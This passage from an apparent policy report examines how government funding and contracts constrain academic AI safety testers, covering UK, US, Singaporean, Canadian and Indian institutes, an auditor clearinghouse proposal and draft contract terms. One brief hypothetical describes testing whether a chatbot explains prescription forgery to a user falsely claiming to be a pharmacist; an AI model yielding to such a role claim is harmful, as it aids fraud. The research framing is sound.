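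The agencies had usually supplied data or commissioned the research on condition that they could control the results, or had employees on the research team who were restricted in what they could do. Those conditions resemble the NIST consortium's control over publication and a secondee's duty of confidentiality. They are less like the terms of a British research grant, under which the academic normally keeps control of the results.

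The survey relied on the academics' own accounts, and officials might have described some of the same events as quality control. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) report in *He who pays the piper calls the tune* that the response rate was 46% and the question covered about five and a half years. If none of the non-respondents had experienced suppression, the true figure would be about 10% rather than 21%, which would still be high enough for a university to take the risk seriously.

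McCrabb and colleagues asked similar questions about published trials of ways to improve health, such as help with giving up smoking. They contacted researchers from 208 trials in several countries, and half replied. Of the 98 who gave usable answers, 18 reported that a funder had tried to suppress findings from that trial. Depending on how many of those who didn't reply had the same experience, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 59%.

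Reports were most common for trials funded by government bodies whose main job isn't research, such as ministries and local councils. None came from researchers with industry or philanthropic money. The numbers are too small to establish a difference between funders, and a sample of published papers would miss any trial that a company kept entirely unpublished. The pattern is still plausible, because a ministry that runs a programme has more to lose from a bad result than a research council that only funds the study. An AI safety institute inside a department that promotes AI is more like the ministry.

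A person's employer also seems to matter. McCrabb and colleagues cite a survey of Australian ecologists in which 34% of government respondents and 30% of industry respondents reported suppression, compared with 5% of those at universities. The suppression mostly concerned internal communication and the media. An academic who moves to a government team may be in the same position as the government respondents, even if she keeps her university post.

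### Delayed research in Britain

*Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016) provides the closest evidence to UK AISI's situation. At the request of the charity Sense about Science, Stephen Sedley, a former Court of Appeal judge, examined research that British government departments had commissioned from outsiders. He took written evidence, interviewed researchers and officials, and used Freedom of Information requests to ask departments what they had commissioned. Only four of the 24 could provide a full list, and ten replied that finding out would cost too much.

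Sedley found "no recent evidence of the indefinite suppression of research", but good evidence of delay. He described nine cases, several of which involved universities.

Researchers at Sheffield estimated that a minimum price of 45p per unit of alcohol would eventually prevent about 625 deaths a year, compared with about 15 for a ban on selling alcohol below cost. They released the study on the day that ministers rejected the minimum price and chose the ban. The researchers had voluntarily agreed at the outset to publish alongside the government's response to a consultation. Consortium members who agree to publish after NIST make a similar promise.

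A team led by Warwick reviewed the growing use of food banks and said the environment department held up its report for eight months. During that time, a welfare minister publicly attributed the growth to the greater number of food banks. The report gave immediate financial crises, often linked to changes in benefits, as an important cause.

A third case ended differently because the academics could publish without the government. The home secretary asked a Bristol professor whether raising the minimum age for a marriage visa would help prevent forced marriages, but declined to publish the largely negative answer. She said she and two reviewers had found faults in the draft. The researchers revised their report and published it independently in 2007. The government raised the age anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the change because the government lacked strong evidence that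 it would work.

Sedley's cases came mostly from press reports, so they can't show how common delay was. He thought departments probably published most outside research on time. Replying for the government in a 2017 debate, Lord Young of Cookham quoted Sedley's finding on indefinite suppression (Parallel Parliament, *Government-commissioned Research Debate*). He also cited England's chief medical officer, who had told the inquiry that clearer rules meant there was no longer a major problem. In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that the inquiry had mostly uncovered disorganisation and that this would surprise nobody who had worked in government.

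In fast-moving research, an eight-month delay in publication can do as much damage as a ban, even if it results from disorganisation. By the time a finding about an AI model becomes public, the model may have been replaced.

The inquiry is only partly relevant to AI testing. It did not cover research council funding, which the Systemic AI Safety Grants more closely resemble. It also excluded work by officials inside departments, because the case for publishing internal advice is more complicated. A secondee's test reports would probably fall into that category. Government guidance at the time exempted national security material and information that would help someone commit a crime from publication. Much of UK AISI's testing concerns those subjects, so a general policy of openness would give a secondee little protection.

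### What governments want from AI

Security agencies need to know whether a model can hack into a power station, and false reassurance would hurt them as much as anyone. Critics sometimes overlook this and assume that governments only want good news about AI. DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute* describes UK AISI's close work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, both of which have strong reasons to want accurate results.

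Those agencies may ask for secrecy precisely because a finding is correct and important. An academic on a testing team can therefore expect the government to want honest work from her and still stop her from publishing it.

Governments have economic and political interests too, and these are more likely to affect the choice of research questions. Oduro, for example, points to the US institute's aim to "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". In Britain, ministers want investment and cheaper public services, so they would least welcome findings about products the government itself uses.

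### How far the contracts protect academics

The claim that contracts leave government interests unchecked is true of only some arrangements. Holman suggests a useful way to judge them. He accepts that academics may do research solely for a government's internal use if everyone agrees to this from the start, but he objects to research that is made public only if the results are flattering.

DSIT's standard grant terms do fairly well on that test, because the university can generally publish without permission. An official who disliked the early results could end the project but couldn't confiscate the work already done.

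The NIST consortium's rule delays good and bad results alike, which is a point in its favour, though NIST could still take longer over an awkward report. The consortium also limits public statements, so a member university is in the unusual position of being financially independent but restricted by contract in what it can say.

Secondees have the least protection over whether their results are released. The institute can decide after seeing the results, so a test can begin without anyone knowing whether it is for internal or public use.

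Checks outside the contracts help a little. Parliament can ask questions, and de Zoete's letter to a committee chair put on the record facts about Anthropic that the public might not otherwise have had. Freedom of Information requests are less dependable, because a department can refuse one that would cost too much to answer. The limit for ministerial departments was generally £600 when Sedley wrote.

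Rules that make it harder for ministers to delay publication could also give them less reason to commission research. Jonathan Portes, an economist who gave evidence to Sedley, called this an "insuperable dilemma". Sedley pointed out that the departments with public registers of their research were among those that commissioned the most. This suggests openness need not discourage ministers, although departments with little to hide may be more willing to keep a register.

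Academics who work through an institute therefore become more dependent on government, but to different degrees. British grant holders risk losing money, and secondees may be unable to tell anyone what they found.

### Several unlike funders

Another answer is to use several assessors with different funders instead of looking for one independent assessor. Every funder has interests, but if those interests differ, a finding that one funder would bury may reach the public through another. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the columnist in Mint that there should be "a diverse range" of evaluators and that UK AISI was a good candidate. These evaluators would assess his own company, and they would not be very diverse if they all took developers' money. Oduro also wants a range of groups involved, with government, industry, academia, civil society and the public all having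 power over AI policy.

The differences between funders matter more than their number. Suppose three teams examine a model, and each has a one-in-five chance of failing to report a serious flaw, through error or pressure. If their failures have unrelated causes, all three will fail less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if they all need the same developer's permission, and the developer refuses everyone one time in ten, the public will learn nothing at least 10% of the time, however many teams there are.

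Some medical evidence suggests that mixed funding makes a difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 trials (about 80%) that industry funded jointly with others. The trials may have differed in other ways, and 80% is still high. The jointly funded trials also involved funders sharing the cost of a single study, whereas this position calls for separate funders to pay for separate studies.

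Independent academic research on AI safety needs funders that don't answer to one another, more than one way to get access to models, and contracts that let researchers publish. It also needs some duplication, because if only one team tests a model for a particular danger, nobody can tell whether a reassuring result reflects the model or the funder's influence.

Current funding goes some way towards the first of these. The Alignment Project has a wider mix of backers than most research programmes, but if UK AISI's own experts dislike an academic's idea, it is unlikely to get past the first stage, and the academic then has to look for money elsewhere.

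Public money for the institutes is also concentrated in Britain, where UK AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to the Mint column. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI should not become a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and could do more elsewhere. Having a separate funder would remove one source of dependence, since academics could criticise the institute's tests without criticising the body that pays them. But British academics would be no more independent if no other funder replaced the money.

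The other conditions are further from being met. Few funders have much reason to pay a team to repeat another team's test, because a new result attracts more attention than a confirmation. In the United States, public model reviews have halted, so an outside team often has no government result to compare with its own.

The largest gap is in access to unreleased models. A foundation, a research council and a foreign government could each pay a different university to run the same test on an open-weight model, and no developer could stop the universities from publishing. All of those universities would need the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model, and the events of September 2026 suggest that some would also need the US government's.

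## Other ways to connect universities with public AI testing

Singapore, Canada and India have given academic bodies a larger formal role in their AI safety institutes than Britain or the United States has. Singapore placed its institute in a university. Canada lets a research organisation outside government run its grants, and India plans to spread the work across a network that includes universities. Other proposals would change who pays and appoints outside assessors, what the law lets academics test, or what their contracts allow.

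### Singapore: an institute on a campus

Nanyang Technological University (NTU) hosts the Digital Trust Centre, a national centre for research on technologies that make digital services more trustworthy. In May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency responsible for the digital economy, made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute's *About Us* explains that IMDA develops policy, deals with other governments and works with the centre on the technical side.

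The Digital Trust Centre has 50 million Singapore dollars from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. According to the centre's *About Us* page, the funding covers five years from October 2022, so it would run out around October 2027. It predates the institute and also pays for other research. IMDA, which develops the policy, would presumably have a say in any renewal.

Lam Kwok Yan, the centre's executive director, was an associate vice-president of NTU when he got the job, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. The centre doesn't disclose on its website who appoints the director. This matters because a director whom only the university could dismiss could more easily publish something IMDA disliked.

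The centre runs research grant calls that it says address problems put forward by industry. It also helps companies develop products. Those duties could conflict with testing, since a centre that has helped improve a product has a reason to want that product to do well in tests.

Much of the institute's published work concerns language. It has tested AI agents in several languages, translated local safety benchmarks with Japan's institute, and studied with Canada's whether AI models grade answers consistently across languages. It also worked with South Korea's institute to study whether agents leak data during routine tasks. Its website carries *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of national institutes. None of the work the institute describes on its website involves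 an unreleased model.

The institute also studies whether people become emotionally dependent on AI, which has little to do with national security. Singapore's government has its own reasons to want AI that suits its population, so this work should not be credited to the university. No public dispute shows what would happen if the centre's researchers and IMDA disagreed about releasing a result, and there is too little evidence to tell whether NTU has made the institute any freer.

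### Canada: grants through a separate body

Canada's institute, launched in November 2024, has two research streams. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs one in which academics propose the research. It works with three national AI institutes, in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. In the other stream, the National Research Council, a federal agency, leads its own projects, according to its statement in CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024).

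The federal government funds CIFAR's programme, which has a budget of C$27 million (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis became the programme's co-directors in December 2024, though CIFAR's notice of their appointment does not name the body that chose them. They lead a council of experts that guides it. CIFAR advertised three of the council's seats to anyone active in Canadian AI, who could apply with a CV and a statement of up to 250 words.

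CIFAR's awards are small and mostly short:

| Announced | Projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 10 one-year grants | C$100,000 each |
| During 2025 | 2 research networks | C$700,000 each |
| February 2026 | 4 projects within the UK-led Alignment Project | C$165,000 each for the first year |
| March 2026 | 8 projects in the social sciences and humanities | Over C$1 million in total |

The first two rows add up to C$2.4 million and 12 projects, matching the 2025 figures in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Each of the ten grants could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). C$100,000 is little for two salaries, so a university would probably need other money to keep both researchers.

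One of the research networks, led from York and Brock universities, is working on AI systems that treat dialects unequally. The other is looking for ways to protect courts from AI-generated evidence. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* lists their directors, all academics. Bias is outside UK AISI's focus, and the NIST consortium no longer has a group for synthetic content. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) describes the March 2026 awards, which took the programme further from weapons and cyberattacks.

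Canada therefore offers the best evidence that academics can study a wider range of questions when a body outside government awards the money. The evidence is weak, because Canadian ministers may have wanted this research anyway. CIFAR's programme also has limits, since Lowey reports that it won't fund research on AI's environmental impact and would begin with current and emerging risks, leaving aside the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

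*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) says the Canadian projects in the Alignment Project draw on fields such as game theory and physics. There is no public sign that CIFAR's grants give anyone access to unreleased models.

### India: a hub and its spokes

India announced its institute in early 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to develop AI. Universities, companies and other partners join a central hub and take on projects, an arrangement the National e-Governance Division (2025) calls "hub and spoke". The government told the upper house of parliament in December 2024 that it had consulted academics, companies and civil society about how the institute should work (Rajya Sabha, 2024).

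There seems to be no separate public budget for the institute, and it is unclear who appoints its head. The selection of projects is better documented. The first round, held before the institute existed, attracted more than 2,000 proposals, NDTV reports, and the government funded eight. The second attracted more than 400. A committee that included technical experts chose five, and the IT ministry announced them, according to The Tribune's *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting-edge solutions for deepfake detection*. About one in 80 proposals succeeded in the second round, a far lower rate than in the British programmes.

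Universities take part in four of the five second-round projects. The Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur is building a detector for faked voices, and another university is working with a company on a tool for finding security weaknesses in AI models. The list published by the Press Information Bureau (2025) also includes a partnership between a university and a state forensic service. A government partner can supply real cases, but it might be reluctant to report that a tool it had adopted gave unreliable evidence.

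These projects mostly build tools, and none appears to need access to an unreleased model. The IndiaAI call for partners gives the institute a broad mandate to ensure that AI in India is safe. Universities in a network could eventually repeat one another's tests and catch mistakes. They would still share a funder, and the institute has published little that shows how free they are to criticise it.

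### A clearinghouse between developers and assessors

In the United States, a September 2026 proposal would put a public body between AI developers and the outsiders who assess them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, notes that developers currently either test their own models or select the outsiders who do. It makes four recommendations, each of which addresses a different source of pressure:

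1. Create a federal clearinghouse that directly oversees AI auditing firms. Somebody other than the developer would then be watching for auditors who had become too lenient.
2. Accredit auditors against minimum standards, so a developer can't hire an unqualified firm because it is cheap or easily satisfied.
3. Finance accredited auditors through fees from developers that opt in. An auditor would depend less on any single client.
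4. Have the clearinghouse assign auditors to audits. A firm would gain nothing by pleasing a developer, because the developer would not choose who got the next job.

Suppose the clearinghouse assigns an accredited university laboratory to assess a new model, and the laboratory finds a serious flaw. The developer can complain, but it can't give next year's audit to a more lenient laboratory. The laboratory is protected mainly because the clearinghouse chooses the auditor. If developers paid into a shared fund but still chose their auditors, the auditors would again be under pressure to please them.

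California already has a weaker version. Two laws signed in September 2026 set up a register of auditors and a voluntary tier of state-recognised evaluators. From 2029, anyone who audits a company's compliance with the state's AI laws must register and have no interest likely to impair their objectivity. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that someone who was responsible at the company for the subject of an audit can't help audit it for 12 months. But according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they assess, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind the bills, acknowledges that this can create a conflict of interest.

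Government certification alone did not stop credit rating agencies from overrating risky securities before 2008, as Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He was criticising a different plan, in which developers would choose among licensed verifiers. Assigning verifiers to developers would stop developers from shopping around, but it wouldn't answer his other objection, that certification can't keep test results out of politics. He notes that vaccines are safe but still politically contested.

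The clearinghouse's main weakness is its exposure to political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral experts. *Loper Bright* told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Garcia and Siegel Singh therefore want private auditors to do the testing and a federal body to oversee them. But an administration that could pressure a government tester could also pressure a government clearinghouse. Officials could refuse to accredit a university that had embarrassed them, or never assign it any work.

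There is some evidence for this risk. The Associated Press reported in November that the US institute had no permanent director and that the head of NIST was filling in. Siegel Singh told the AP she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". A clearinghouse could partly protect itself by publishing its reasons for refusing accreditation and choosing assessors at random from those qualified for the job. If ten laboratories qualified, each would have a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, even if an official disliked it.

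Income from the fees could also be unreliable because developers may opt out. If three companies join and one leaves after a bad report, the other two have to pay more or the clearinghouse has to order fewer audits. Kalkar and colleagues' compulsory fund would avoid this but would need a law that companies might oppose.

After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, the origin of today's TÜV inspection bodies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses it as a model for AI. An association that insures the boilers it inspects loses money when one explodes, so it has a strong reason to inspect them properly. But AI developers who pay a fee don't share one another's losses.

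Accreditation could be expensive for universities. California's registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which is easier for a company than for a small university research group. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, that warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from competition. Standards are also hard to set while the science is unsettled. The center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. It is harder for an accreditor to check whether a laboratory's tests predict real harm than whether the laboratory keeps good records.

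Singapore already accredits commercial testers through the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to IMDA, as GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* explains. The criteria in the foundation's *Launch of the AI Tester Accreditation Programme* are technical competence, readiness to operate, sound finances and good standing. These criteria are sensible, but a competent and solvent firm can still depend on its biggest client.

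### Legal protection for outside testers

Academics outside these schemes may face legal trouble when they test a company's model without its consent. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, which presents researcher Deborah Raji's ideas, some companies have used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop outside auditors from gathering data. A safe harbour would protect researchers from such action if they met certain conditions.

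Suppose a lecturer suspects that a chatbot will explain how to forge a prescription if the user claims to be a pharmacist. To find out how often it does, she has to send thousands of requests that the company's terms forbid. Under a safe harbour, the company could not sue her if she acted in good faith. The safe harbour might require her to leave customers' data alone and give the company time to fix the flaw before she published.

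A safe harbour for researchers could come from a law or from a company's promise. A promise is quicker to arrange, but the company can withdraw it. A law lasts longer but might not stop the company from closing a researcher's account, which would end the study. A good safe harbour would protect researchers from both lawsuits and account closures.

A clearinghouse would have to distinguish researchers from paid auditors. The NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, suggested in 2024 that outside evaluation may need liability for auditors and protection for researchers. An auditor who carelessly approves a dangerous model should perhaps pay for the damage, but a researcher shouldn't be punished for reporting a flaw. A professor who worked for a clearinghouse while doing her own research could fall under both rules.

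A safe harbour makes researchers more independent of developers mainly in publishing results, because a company can no longer silence a critic by threatening to sue. It costs the government little, but it doesn't give a lecturer an unreleased model, a version with the safeguards off, or a research assistant.

### Public computing

Shared public computers would help universities spend less on large tests. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) lists shortages of computing power, data, money and trained people among the barriers to outside evaluation. If a university rents a machine for $20 an hour and runs an open-weight model on 100 eight-hour tasks ten times each, the rental comes to $160,000, which exceeds the amount of a single one-year CIFAR grant.

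With public machines, academics could run such a test without asking a developer for free computing time, as some Alignment Project researchers in effect have to. They could also repeat another team's test, which few funders will pay for. However, whoever allocates the machines gains some control over which questions get studied. A programme that reserved them for national priorities would be unlikely to approve a study of dialect bias, so peer review matters as much here as it does for grants.

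Academics cannot run a closed model on their own machines, however much computing power they have, because the developer does not release the weights. More computing power would also not supply the experts needed to test models. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* describes a "substantial gap" between demand for people who can do this work and the number available, and recommends spending more on training students.

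NIST is offering researchers a narrower option through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, in which volunteers can have AI models tested on data that developers have never seen. NIST provides the data, measures and scoring, according to its *FAQs*. A university can therefore learn how well its model performs, but it doesn't choose the test.

### What each design changes

The table compares these designs with the arrangements in Britain and the United States.

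| Design | What it could improve | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Institute in a university (Singapore) | Possibly method, if academics run the tests | Government still pays; too little evidence on release |
| Grants through a separate body (Canada) | Question: ministers needn't choose projects | Small grants; the separate body has its own priorities |
| University network (India) | Possibly method, through repeated tests | Government selects and funds the projects |
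| Clearinghouse | Payment and ending, against developers | Assessors don't choose what they audit; officials could favour some of them |
| Safe harbour | Release, against developers | No new access, money or staff |
| Public computing | Method and payment, against developers | Government may control who gets time |

None of these arrangements lets academics obtain an unreleased model against the developer's wishes. A clearinghouse might come closest if developers that opted in had to supply unreleased models, but they could still opt out.

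### Terms a university could ask for

A university that works with an institute can try to negotiate better contract terms. The terms below are in plain language, and a lawyer would need to tighten them. Each has at least a partial precedent in something a government has already accepted.

| Draft term | Existing precedent |
|---|---|
| The university may publish 60 days after sending the institute a paper, even if the institute has published nothing. | The NIST consortium agreement sets a 30-day limit, but only for members' review of results that NIST circulates. |
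| The institute may ask the university to remove only proprietary information it supplied, personal data, and details that would help someone carry out an attack. | US export regulations allow a sponsor to check a paper for proprietary information it supplied. |
| University staff may discuss the institute and government policy in their own names without clearance. They may not reveal protected information or claim official endorsement. | DSIT's grant agreement lets researchers use the grant to give evidence to parliamentary committees and offer independent advice to government. |
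| Experts outside the institute rank proposals. If the institute departs from the ranking, it publishes its reasons. | Outside reviewers and an expert panel assessed the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants. |
| Either side may publish the agreement, its amendments and the sums paid. | NIST and DSIT have published standard versions of their agreements. |
| If the arrangement ends, the university keeps its earlier results and may publish them on the same terms as before. | Under DSIT's grant agreement, the university owns the material it produces. |

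Governments would probably object to the 60-day limit because a developer may need longer to fix a dangerous flaw. The contract could allow an extension for the details of the flaw if the institute gave a written security reason, and the university could still publish the rest. This would replace the open-ended wait in the consortium's publication clause with one that officials have to justify.

Officials might also say that they can't list every kind of dangerous information in advance, and that harmless facts may become dangerous when combined. That is sometimes true of work on weapons. An arbitrator with a security clearance could settle disputed cases, which would be slower than letting the institute decide but harder to abuse. An American university should also check the term with its export control office, because a required security review could put its research exemption at risk.

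On freedom to comment, the ban on claiming endorsement should address NIST's concern about companies that advertise their membership. Officials have a stronger objection to a secondee commenting freely, because colleagues could doubt her impartiality if she criticised a minister. She could accept tighter limits during the secondment in return for a clear right to speak afterwards about policy and anything already public.

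An institute could argue that it knows better than outside academics which research it needs. The Haldane principle has never required peer review of everything a department buys, and specialists in a small field may favour their friends. The draft term lets the institute make the final choice and requires it only to explain that choice. The institute could reduce favouritism by including reviewers from other fields, as the Systemic programme did.

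The case against publishing agreements is weaker, since both governments already publish their standard terms. The parties could black out any developer's secrets or individual's salary in a signed contract.

The exit term could tempt a university to leave as soon as it had an exciting result and publish before its partners. Keeping the same 60-day limit after it leaves removes most of that temptation. Officials may also worry that unfinished work would mislead people, but the university can state that the project ended early and that the institute has not endorsed the results.

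Few universities could win these terms alone, since neither DSIT nor NIST tailors its standard agreement to a single university. Several universities would have a better chance if they asked for the same wording, particularly before signing. At that point the institute still needs their experts, and the universities have not yet hired anyone with its money.
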